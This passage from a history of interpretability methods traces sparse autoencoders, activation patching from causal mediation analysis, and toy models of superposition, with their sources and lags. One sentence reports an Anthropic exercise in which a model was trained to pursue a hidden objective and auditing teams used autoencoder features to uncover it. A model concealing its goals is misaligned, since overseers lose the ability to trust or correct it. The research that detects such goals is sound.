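Anant Subramanian and colleagues replaced the search with a sparse autoencoder in 2018, again on word vectors. A year later, Olshausen himself co-wrote *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which split the vector for "apple" into factors for technology, fruit, dessert and organisms. When the researchers added a multiple of their "female" factor to the vector for "king", the nearest word was "queen". They couldn't identify a meaning for somewhat under 10% of the factors.

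Olshausen also co-authored the earliest known paper to apply dictionary learning to a transformer, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The team ran text through a 12-layer BERT model and learned one dictionary for the vectors from all its layers, using a full search to find each vector's coefficients. One factor in the dictionary responded to "left" as a verb, as in "the mob eventually left". In the fourth layer, that factor's coefficient alone distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model trained specifically to label parts of speech. Other factors responded to conversions between units of measurement, to misfortunes, and to the opening lines of biographies.

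Mechanistic researchers took up the idea only after September 2022, when an Anthropic team published its study of superposition and suggested dictionary learning as one way to find more features than a model has dimensions. Three months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture published their first results. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes a test much like the one Olshausen and Field ran on artificial images. The researchers made artificial activations from twice as many known features as there were dimensions, then trained a plain sparse autoencoder on them. To their slight surprise, it recovered almost all the features, even with a dictionary several times larger than necessary, as long as the penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. Activations from a small language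 model gave rather different results, which the team said needed more experiments.

In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, found that autoencoder features in another small language model were substantially easier to interpret than its neurons. Bricken and colleagues published their much more detailed study in October. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its feed-forward layer. They most closely examined a dictionary of 4,096 features, one of which responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and no single neuron responded to it in a similar way. One team member rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. Scores above 8 meant "quite interpretable",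 and the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally got from the layer, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary.

Much larger runs followed in 2024. In May, Anthropic extracted as many as 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In June, OpenAI reported an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions lowered its performance to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary still missed a lot of the information in the activations. In August, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for every layer of two of its Gemma 2 models.

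### Who carried the idea, and how long it took

The route of this import is better documented than most. Olshausen co-wrote both the 1996 paper and the 2021 one, and the other teams credited the source from the start. Faruqui's and Arora's teams both cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper, and Conjecture's report cites the 1996 one alongside work by Chen, Donoho and others in signal processing.

Trenton Bricken provides another link to neuroscience. His Harvard doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), includes *Towards Monosemanticity* as a chapter, and others that relate transformers to the cerebellum. He thanks Olshausen for helping to bring him to Berkeley's centre for theoretical neuroscience as a visiting researcher, and he writes that the method "builds directly on work around sparse coding" in research on how the brain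 represents images. He had also commented on a draft of the Conjecture report. The earlier citations agree with the thesis, although he wrote it afterwards and could have made the history tidier than it was.

The one-pass encoder came from machine learning, where researchers had been training sparse autoencoders on images and other data for years. Andrew Ng was teaching the method at Stanford by 2011. Mechanistic interpretability researchers therefore took only the principle from neuroscience and signal processing. Because they knew both that work and the machine-learning literature, the advance counts as an import that passed through an intermediate field.

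The lag depends on which application counts as the first use:

| Possible first use | Year | Raw lag from 1996 | Opportunity date | Adjusted lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding of word vectors | 2015 | 19 years | 2013 (word2vec) | 2 years |
| Atoms of discourse | 2016 | 20 years | 2013 | 3 years |
| Sparse coding of a transformer's activations | 2021 | 25 years | 2017 (transformer) | 4 years |
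| Sparse autoencoder on a transformer's activations | 2022 | 26 years | 2017 | 5 years |
| Detailed evidence of interpretable features | 2023 | 27 years | 2017 | 6 years |

The year 2015 best fits the definition of first use. Faruqui and colleagues used some vectors from neural networks and tested whether people could interpret the result. If word vectors don't count because they are fixed entries in a table, while activations change with every input, the date moves to 2021. There is also some doubt about whether the 2021 dictionary, by Yun and colleagues, was overcomplete. They say such dictionaries typically are, but Bricken and colleagues call this one undercomplete. If overcompleteness is essential, the date for transformers moves to 2022.

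The adjusted lags are short because they are counted from word2vec or the transformer. If they were counted from networks with hidden layers, which were common well before 1996, the adjusted lag to 2015 would be the full 19 years.

Uptake was fairly quick by comparison. A third group had applied the idea to word vectors by 2018 or 2019, depending on whether two groups at Carnegie Mellon count as independent, so the uptake delay was three or four years. Groups at Berkeley, Conjecture and Anthropic had all applied it to transformers by 2023, two years after the first of them did.

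### What held the import back

The method was ready early. The algorithm worked in 1996, a version for non-negative coefficients appeared in 2002, and Yun and colleagues relied on a fast search algorithm from 2009.

Computing power can't explain most of the delay either. Yun and colleagues trained their BERT dictionary in about two days on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti, a graphics card made for video games. Computing power did limit later work. Bricken and colleagues used 20,000 times as many training examples as Olshausen and Field, and found that more data made the features sharper.

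The best explanation is that few people had a reason to try sparse coding. Researchers studying word vectors needed a method like it early, because nobody expected the individual numbers in a word vector to mean anything. Researchers studying image models had found many neurons that seemed meaningful, so they could hope that polysemantic neurons were exceptions or that better training would remove them. The superposition hypothesis gave them a reason to try sparse coding, because it holds that networks pack sparse features into fewer dimensions than there are features, which is the problem sparse coding addresses. The Conjecture report opens with this motivation and appeared only three months after the superposition study.

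Even then, Anthropic's researchers gave a good deal of time to a different solution, which was to train models whose neurons would have one meaning each. Bricken and colleagues explain why they gave up on it. Imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two. The average losses are

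$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69 .$$

The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, so training favours it even without superposition. An autoencoder trained afterwards to reconstruct activations has a different loss, which doesn't create the same pressure.

Yun and colleagues' 2021 paper had little effect, even though they had a reason to use sparse dictionaries, a transformer to apply them to and striking examples more than a year before the superposition study. They presented their method as a visualisation tool for NLP, when NLP and mechanistic interpretability researchers seldom read each other's work. The method had in effect already been imported, and much of the remaining delay was the time it took for people elsewhere in interpretability to want it.

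### Sparse autoencoders since 2025

By early 2025, researchers were comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks, often with disappointing results. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 datasets, including cases with little data or unreliable labels, where interpretable features ought to help. Classifiers that used autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary ones. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes on the raw activations detected harmful requests better than probes on autoencoder features, especially when the requests differed from those in training. The team said it would deprioritize basic research on sparse autoencoders.

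Other studies raised doubts about whether the features belong to the model. Bricken and colleagues had trained an autoencoder on a transformer with shuffled weights and could interpret little of the result apart from features for single tokens. Thomas Heap and colleagues extended the test to larger models in 2025, scored the features automatically, and got similar scores for random and trained transformers. This may reflect the scoring more than the features, since a feature that fires on one common word is easy to explain but isn't very informative. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of a Llama model from different random starting points, and only about 30% of the features recurred. In February 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues reported that autoencoders trained on artificial data recovered 9% of the true features while accounting for 71% of the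 variance. Conjecture's near-perfect recovery in 2022 evidently depended on how the researchers had built their artificial data.

These results count against the strongest hope, that a dictionary would provide a definitive list of a model's real features. They count less against using dictionaries for more modest purposes. In an exercise Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked other teams to discover it. Autoencoder features helped some of the teams succeed. Google DeepMind released a second Gemma Scope in December 2025, despite its change of priorities. Kenny Peng and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the good and bad results are compatible because sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, while a direct method is usually better at detecting or controlling a known concept.

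## Activation patching, from causal inference

A network's activations can contain a feature that the network never uses. Activation patching tests whether the network uses a feature by copying an activation from one run into another. Researchers use it to measure how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, a measure that epidemiology and statistics developed for studying treatments. An NLP team brought that measure to language models in 2020 and cited its sources, so this is a clear import. But a second team began swapping activations in the same month for other reasons, so it is doubtful that the technique depended on the import.

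### Patching on one pair of prompts

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used patching to study gender bias in GPT-2. After the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. Changing one word multiplies the ratio by more than 90. The researchers wanted to know which parts of the network pass that change on to the output.

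To test a single neuron, they first run the model on "The man said that" and record the neuron's activation at "man". Then they run it on "The nurse said that", but overwrite the neuron's activation at "nurse" with the recorded value. Everything downstream computes as usual from the altered state. Suppose the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.21 (a made-up result). The neuron's indirect effect is then

$$\frac{0.21}{0.14} - 1 = 0.5 .$$

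On the same scale, the total effect of changing the word is $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6, so this neuron alone would transmit very little of it.

One can also run the "man" prompt while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value. This measures the direct effect, which is the part of the effect of changing the prompt that doesn't pass through the neuron.

### A formula from epidemiology

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, explained the same idea with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease too. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that passes through aspirin, one would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken while on it. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, wrote the average result as

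$$\text{NIE}(x, x^*) = E\big[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}\big] - E\big[Y_{x^*}\big] .$$

Here $Y$ is the patient's outcome, $x$ is treatment, $x^*$ is no treatment, and $Z_x$ is the amount of aspirin the patient would take if treated. NIE stands for natural indirect effect. In the GPT-2 experiment, $x^*$ is the "nurse" prompt, $x$ is the "man" prompt, $Z$ is the neuron's activation, and $Y$ is the ratio of "he" to "she". Vig and colleagues use this expression, which they credit to Pearl, and change it only by dividing by the baseline ratio, because the ratios vary so much from prompt to prompt.

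The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland introduced this quantity before Pearl's paper, calling it the pure indirect effect. Their 1992 paper, *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomised trial of the treatment can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Pearl credits them with the reason, which is that learning how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken on the drug requires giving that patient the drug. The patient then no longer counts as untreated, so the same people would have to go through the trial twice.

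This is easy with a neural network, because researchers can run the same prompt as often as they like and set any activation to any value. Much of the statistical literature on mediation (effects that pass through an intermediate step) deals with the assumptions needed when nobody can repeat the experiment. Vig's team could keep the definitions and skip nearly all of that work.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

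To study neurons, the team combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. To study attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". In these tests they patched the head's attention weights. They worked mainly with five versions of GPT-2, from 82 million to about 1.6 billion parameters.

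Larger models were generally more sensitive to gender. On one set of sentences, Winobias, the total effect was 0.12 in the smallest model and 1.05 in the largest, compared with 0.07 in a network with random weights. The effect was also concentrated in a small share of the components. In the 117-million-parameter model, patching 10 attention heads, most of them in the middle layers, had as much effect as patching all 144. Patching about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as patching all of them.

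The general pattern held for two other models that predict text in order. Results for BERT and similar models, which fill in blanks, were mixed and depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

### Swapping activations to test an algorithm

Also in April 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts published *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization in Neural Natural Language Inference Models*, which drew on an idea from cognitive science. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that human thought is modular, in that people combine abilities they already have into new ones. The researchers asked whether BERT does something similar when it judges whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, "The three children are not holding plants" implies that they are not holding flowers. Without the "not", the inference is reversed, and holding flowers implies holding plants.

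Their test swapped representations between two examples. If replacing the vector at some location changes the answer in the same way as replacing the words, that location holds the information the model uses about those words. In a revised version they named the swap an interchange intervention and ran about seven million of them at one location, one for every pair of examples in their dataset. They compared the results with the predictions of a short algorithm that works out how the two nouns are related, then reverses the relation if the sentence contains "not". They found four groups of examples, the largest with 98 members, within which every swap had the predicted effect. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would be below one hundred-millionth. The dataset had 2,678 examples, though, so this is evidence that BERT follows the algorithm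 some of the time.

The revised paper described the method as "not yet formally grounded". Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), published at a conference in 2019, had recently introduced a theory that could ground it. The theory defined when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a more detailed one. Roughly, each variable in the simple model must correspond to a group of variables in the detailed one, and intervening on the variable or on its group must have matching results. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this definition to neural networks.

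They explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x + y$, stores the sum at a location $L$, and then adds $z$. Run it on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), and copy the vector at $L$ from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be

$$(4 + 5) + 3 = 12 .$$

If the network gives the predicted answer for every such pair, and passes the corresponding test for $z$, the two-step algorithm is an abstraction of the network. Vig's team had measured how much a component matters, whereas an interchange intervention tests a claim about what the component represents. Geiger's team also used these interventions to compare two networks trained on a hard inference task. A BERT model that got 88% of the answers right partly matched the causal structure of the logic behind the task, while an older kind of network that got 46%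 right showed no sign of it.

The two teams seem to have started independently. Their papers came out too close together for either to have grown out of the other, and the first Geiger paper bases its argument on Fodor, while Vig's uses Pearl. But the revised Geiger paper cites both Vig and Pearl. It credits the insight that an algorithm can be treated as a causal model to a 2017 paper by Thomas Icard, who became a co-author in 2021. Vig's team also had someone from the source field, Daniel Nevo, a statistician who works on causal inference.

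Interchange interventions are therefore best classed as a convergent reinvention, to which the team added an imported theory a year later. If researchers with no evident interest in mediation were already copying activations between runs, interpretability would probably have had patching in 2020 even without the first import. Vig's team did gain an exact definition of the quantity from epidemiology, along with some warnings about it.

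### Earlier interventions and a misdated origin

Researchers had been altering activations for at least two years by then. Mueller and colleagues trace the current wave of this work to 2017 and 2018. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained a classifier to read grammatical number from a recurrent network's activations, then used its gradients to push the activations towards the right answer. In 2019 David Bau and colleagues forced neurons on or off in networks that generate images, which could make objects such as trees appear or vanish. A related study did the same with neurons in translation models.

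None of this work drew on mediation analysis, though Bau's team did report "average causal effects", a standard term in statistics. It also lacked the defining step of patching, which is to give a component the value it would have had on a different, carefully matched input ($Z_x$ in Pearl's formula). These researchers instead inserted a value that came from a gradient, or one that was high or zero. The patching step is specific enough that Vig's use of it counts as evidence of borrowing, which the citations confirm.

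The 2022 paper that Nanda's guide credited with patching is usually known as ROME, after the editing method it introduced. Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a large GPT-2 model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". In a procedure they called causal tracing, they added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" until the model stopped giving the right answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which restored the answer. The most effective places included feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the name. They then changed individual facts by editing those layers, although Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

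ROME made patching famous but didn't present the underlying idea as new. It cited both Vig and Pearl, and Yonatan Belinkov was a co-author of ROME and of Vig's paper. The guide's date was wrong by only two years, but more seriously, it hid how the idea reached interpretability. A reader who traced patching only as far as ROME would have thought that people who edit language models invented it, and would have had no reason to look in epidemiology.

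### How long the import took

| Advance | Label | Source date | First use | Raw lag | Adjusted lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation analysis of network components | Import | 1992 (Robins and Greenland) | 2020 | 28 years | 3 years |
| The same, counted from Pearl's formula | Import | 2001 | 2020 | 19 years | 3 years |
| Causal abstraction of networks | Import | 2019 (Beckers and Halpern) | 2021 | 2 years | 2 years |

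I count the adjusted lags for mediation analysis from 2017, when the transformer appeared. But the method doesn't require a transformer, and anyone could have tried it on the small networks of the 1990s. If the count started with those networks, the adjusted lags would equal the raw ones. The first use could also be dated a year earlier, since Vig's team mention that Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie applied mediation analysis to black-box models in 2019. However, that study used simple datasets and didn't measure indirect effects.

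Causal abstraction reached interpretability much faster, partly because the theory was so new. The theory's starting date is debatable. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) starts its history of the theory with 2017 work by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, which would make the lag four years.

The uptake delay for patching was about two years. Vig's and Geiger's teams were the first two groups to use it. ROME shares an author with Vig's paper, so the third independent group was arguably Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose researchers used a form of patching in late 2022 to find a circuit in GPT-2.

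Demand probably explains the timing better than any technical obstacle. Until about 2019, NLP researchers mostly studied networks with probes. Critics kept pointing out that a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Mueller and colleagues think these doubts pushed people towards causal methods, and Vig's paper opens with the same criticism. Once researchers began asking whether a network uses the information it represents, they needed a theory of causation, which had been available for decades.

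### Interactions between components

In June 2026, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed that patching can give very different answers depending on its direction. Take two prompts, 0 and 1, and one component. Write $Y_{ij}$ for the output when the rest of the network runs on prompt $i$ and the component has its value from prompt $j$. Copying the component's value from prompt 1 into the run on prompt 0 measures

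$$Y_{01} - Y_{00} ,$$

while starting from prompt 1 and taking that value away measures

$$Y_{11} - Y_{10} .$$

The second result minus the first is the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00} .$$

An example in Pearl's paper illustrates the difference. A patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin does nothing alone, then $Y_{11} = 1$ and the other three outcomes are 0. Giving the untreated patient aspirin has no effect, but taking it away from the treated patient undoes the cure, and the interaction is 1. If instead either the drug or aspirin alone is enough for a cure, only $Y_{00}$ is 0. Adding aspirin then cures the untreated patient, removing it does the treated patient no harm, and the interaction is −1.

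Both patterns occur in GPT-2. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined the circuit that Redwood's researchers had found, which completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Prompt 1 was a sentence of this kind, and prompt 0 used three different names, with no repetition. When the researchers inserted the prompt 1 value of one head that copies the answer into the run on prompt 0, the right name's score rose by 2.575 relative to the wrong name's. When they inserted the head's prompt 0 value into the run on prompt 1, its effect was only 0.294, and its rank among the model's 144 heads fell from first to twelfth. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern, with almost no effect in the run on prompt 0, where other heads had no repetition to act on, but a clear effect in the run on prompt 1.

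Groups of heads also interact. Knocking out the circuit's 26 heads lowered the model's score on the same measure by 4.75 points. Knocking out all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68 points, because without the circuit the remaining heads favour the wrong name.

How large an interaction can get depends on three things:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert .$$

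The first factor is how far the change of prompt moves the component, and the second is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component. The third is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$, the function the later layers compute, over the states that the four runs span. If $\Psi$ is linear there, the interaction is zero. The bound fits the results. When the prompts differed only in whether a word was singular or plural, the two directions gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2's heads (correlation 0.996). With the three-name prompts, the correlation was 0.51, and in a larger GPT-2 model it was 0.15.

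Vaidvanathan and colleagues write that interaction "has been present in every activation patching study". This is too strong, partly because of how they name the effects. Their "pure" indirect effect is, as they explain in a footnote, what Pearl called the natural indirect effect. By their account, patching from prompt 1 into prompt 0 gives the pure effect, and the reverse direction, now more common, gives the pure effect plus the interaction. But the formula for INT stays the same if the two prompts trade places, so either direction gives a pure effect if the prompt being patched into is treated as the baseline. Still, a single patching score depends on the state of the rest of the network, so researchers should run both directions before they rank components.

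Epidemiologists knew all this long ago. Robins and Greenland warned in their paper's abstract that direct and indirect effects can't be separated when the exposure and the intermediate step interact. In 2001 Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, and that in linear models the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The formula for INT is also standard. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, a paper from the medical literature, credits the corresponding split of the total effect to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele.

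Vig's paper, the first import, also addressed this problem. An appendix states the condition that the two directions agree, calls it a no-interaction assumption, cites the causal literature for it, and checks it. On the Winobias sentences, plotting one direction against the other gave a line with a slope of 1.04, with a fair amount of scatter. The team also reported that neurons interact strongly. In the 117-million-parameter model, the effects of patching neurons one at a time added up to 4.0, while patching them all at once had an effect of 112.3.

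The warning got lost as patching spread among people who had learned it from other interpretability researchers. The shorter conference version of Vig's paper probably contributed, because it left out how the total effect splits into parts. In 2024 Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda pointed out that the two directions can disagree, and explained this by comparing circuits to AND and OR gates. That covered part of what epidemiologists already knew. It took until 2026 for someone to go back to the causal literature and restore the rest, so part of an import completed in 2020 had to be repeated.

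### Attribution patching and pruning

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which is slow when a model has millions of neurons. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, replaces the runs with an estimate based on slopes:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a} .$$

Two ordinary runs supply the old and new activations, and one backward pass supplies the slopes for every component at once.

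This is very close to the score that Mozer and Smolensky used to trim networks in 1988, which was the slope of the error $E$ with respect to a multiplier $\alpha$ on a unit's output $a$, with the sign reversed. By the chain rule, the score at $\alpha = 1$ is

$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha} = -a\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial a} = (0 - a)\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial a} ,$$

which is attribution patching with the error as the output and zero as the new activation. The later formula differs only in taking the new activation from another prompt, and that part comes from patching.

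The raw gap is 35 years, but the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing. A straight-line approximation is one of the first things anyone with mathematical training would try when an exact calculation is too slow, and Nanda presented the method as such an approximation to patching. Still, mechanistic researchers knew the pruning literature by then, since a 2023 paper on automated circuit discovery by Arthur Conmy and colleagues used Michel's score for attention heads as a baseline. Convergent reinvention is the most likely label, with near import as the alternative.

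Knowing the older work could still have helped. In 2024 János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that attribution patching misses some important components. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change in an activation barely alters the attention weights, so the slope is close to zero even when swapping in a new activation would redirect the head completely. They corrected for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly. Researchers who pruned networks had also encountered flat slopes, but theirs arose because training drives the slope of the error towards zero. Mozer and Smolensky avoided the problem by measuring relevance with a different error function, and LeCun's group by using the second derivative.

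## Toy models of superposition, beside compressed sensing and neural coding

Activation patching usually measures one neuron or attention head at a time. That can mislead if, as the superposition hypothesis holds, a network spreads each feature over many neurons and represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that do this and worked out when it happens. Their experiment appears to be native to interpretability, but the mathematics that limits superposition came from signal processing, and researchers in several other fields had most of the related ideas first.

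### The experiment

It is hard to test the hypothesis on a real model because nobody knows what the model's features are. The Anthropic team therefore made up the features. An input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m < n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

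$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$, and the network uses the same matrix to read the features back. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 ,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs. In one set of runs, 20 features shared 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before.

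Without the ReLU, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest, much as principal component analysis would. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A smaller network with five features and two dimensions stored two features when none were sparse, four at 80% sparsity, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, at 90%.

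The ReLU matters because it removes some of the interference between features. When only feature $i$ is active, with value 1, and there is no bias, it adds $W_j \cdot W_i$ to the reconstruction of every other feature $j$. In a linear network, the square of that number adds to the loss whatever its sign, and "Toy Models of Superposition" showed that the benefit of storing extra features then never outweighs the added loss. The ReLU turns negative values into zero, so two features with opposite directions don't interfere unless both are active.

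### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, simplify it by letting each feature be either 0 or 1, with probability $p$ of being 1, independently of the other. One option is $W = (1, 0)$, which keeps the first feature and loses the second. The expected error is then $p$. The other is $W = (1, -1)$, which stores the difference $h = x_1 - x_2$ and reconstructs the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. For $p = 0.1$:

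| Input | Stored value | Reconstruction | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.81 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.09 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.09 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 0.01 |

The expected error is $2p^2$, or 0.02, against 0.1 for dropping a feature. Storing both is better whenever $p$ is below one half.

Importance shifts the threshold. If the second feature is only $r$ times as important as the first, dropping it costs $rp$ and storing both costs $(1 + r)p^2$, so storing both is better when

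$$p < \frac{r}{1+r} .$$

A feature one-tenth as important as the other is worth storing only if each feature is active less than about 9% of the time. At that threshold, the better setting switches abruptly from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -1)$. Elhage and colleagues call this jump a phase change and found it both in a calculation like this one and in trained networks.

Some of the jump's sharpness comes from comparing only a few candidate solutions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, in a comment on the paper, and found that the best weights sometimes change gradually from one setting towards another. He also found a solution that the team had missed. When both features are important and often active, both weights can settle near 0.71, which makes the network confuse the two features.

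Shi and colleagues use the same example to show how much feature recovery depends on the readout. The ReLU readout accounts for 89% of each feature's variance at $p = 0.1$ and 99% at $p = 0.01$, while the best linear readout accounts for 50% at any $p$. A researcher who relied on a linear probe could wrongly conclude that the network represents these features badly.

### Polytopes and shared neurons

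With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the team measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2} ,$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one. A feature in an opposite pair has $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. In a triangle the cosine between any two directions is $-1/2$, which gives $1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3$. The trained features clustered at these fractions and at those for tetrahedra (3/4), pentagons (2/5) and square antiprisms (3/8). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electric charges that repel one another settle on a sphere.

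Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly a quirk of their model, and they seem to have been right. Adam Scherlis and colleagues at Redwood Research studied a version that replaced the ReLU with a quadratic function. It tended to put many features into one large block, whereas the original formed small polytopes.

Another network, with 40 neurons, had to compute the absolute values of 100 features rather than only store the features. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a network would normally need two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would cover 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the trained network approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons.

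One of the tricks is lopsided. Suppose a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight $-1/2$, and passes its value on to their outputs with weights $1/2$ and 2. If A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, which adds a correct 1 to A's output and a false 4 to B's. If B is $-1$, the neuron's value is $1/2$, which adds a correct 1 to B's output and a false $1/4$ to A's. A's output therefore gets less interference than B's, and a second neuron suppresses B's output when A would disturb it.

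### Where the idea of superposed features came from

Elhage and colleagues say that superposition is not a new idea. They describe their contribution to interpretability as directly demonstrating that it occurs in neural networks under fairly natural conditions, offering a theory of when and why it occurs, and discovering its geometry.

Elhage and colleagues revised *Toy Models of Superposition* after publication, and the changes help to separate what they had in mind from what they learned later. In the first version, they trace the idea of superposition in neural networks to two sources. One is the hypothesis in *Zoom In*, which Olah's group had proposed to explain polysemantic neurons. The other is a 2019 study by Brian Cheung and colleagues, including Bruno Olshausen, on storing several whole models in one set of weights. The 57 references do not include Arora's work on word vectors,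 which had described the vector for an ambiguous word as a superposition of its meanings. In the revised version, they call Arora's work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of, and they thank Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing out related work they had missed.

Convergent reinvention fits the documents better than import, because the citation came late and the revised version describes the two lines of work as parallel. But the idea could have passed from Arora to the circuits researchers through Gabriel Goh without anyone remembering its source. According to the revised version, Goh extended Arora's "atoms of discourse" to other kinds of vectors. He did this in 2016, and later co-wrote *Zoom In* and commented on a draft of *Toy Models of Superposition*. If the idea did come through him, it would be a near import, since word vectors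 belong to machine learning.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) credits Paul Smolensky with formally defining superposition in 1990, before the toy models. On his definition, a representation is superposed if the vector for "A and B" is the sum of the vectors for A and for B. A network with a separate neuron for every feature can satisfy this. The definition therefore describes how features combine but leaves open how many can fit, which is what the toy models study.

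Readers pointed out a closer match in vector symbolic architectures, a family of models from theoretical neuroscience that compute with sums of high-dimensional, nearly perpendicular vectors. A year before the toy models, Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021) had called "computing in superposition" the distinguishing feature of this approach. Elhage and colleagues gave almost the same name to their result on absolute values, probably by coincidence. They mention these architectures only in a list added to *Toy Models of Superposition* after publication, where they say they don't understand the work deeply enough to review it.

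### Compressed sensing

David Donoho, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and others founded compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few linear measurements, around 2005 and 2006. If a signal has $n$ entries and at most $k$ of them are not zero, suitable measurements can recover it when their number $m$ is a modest multiple of $k \log(n/k)$. Under fairly general conditions no method can do much better, which mathematicians write as

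$$m = \Omega\big(k \log(n/k)\big) ,$$

meaning that $m$ must be at least some constant times the expression in brackets.

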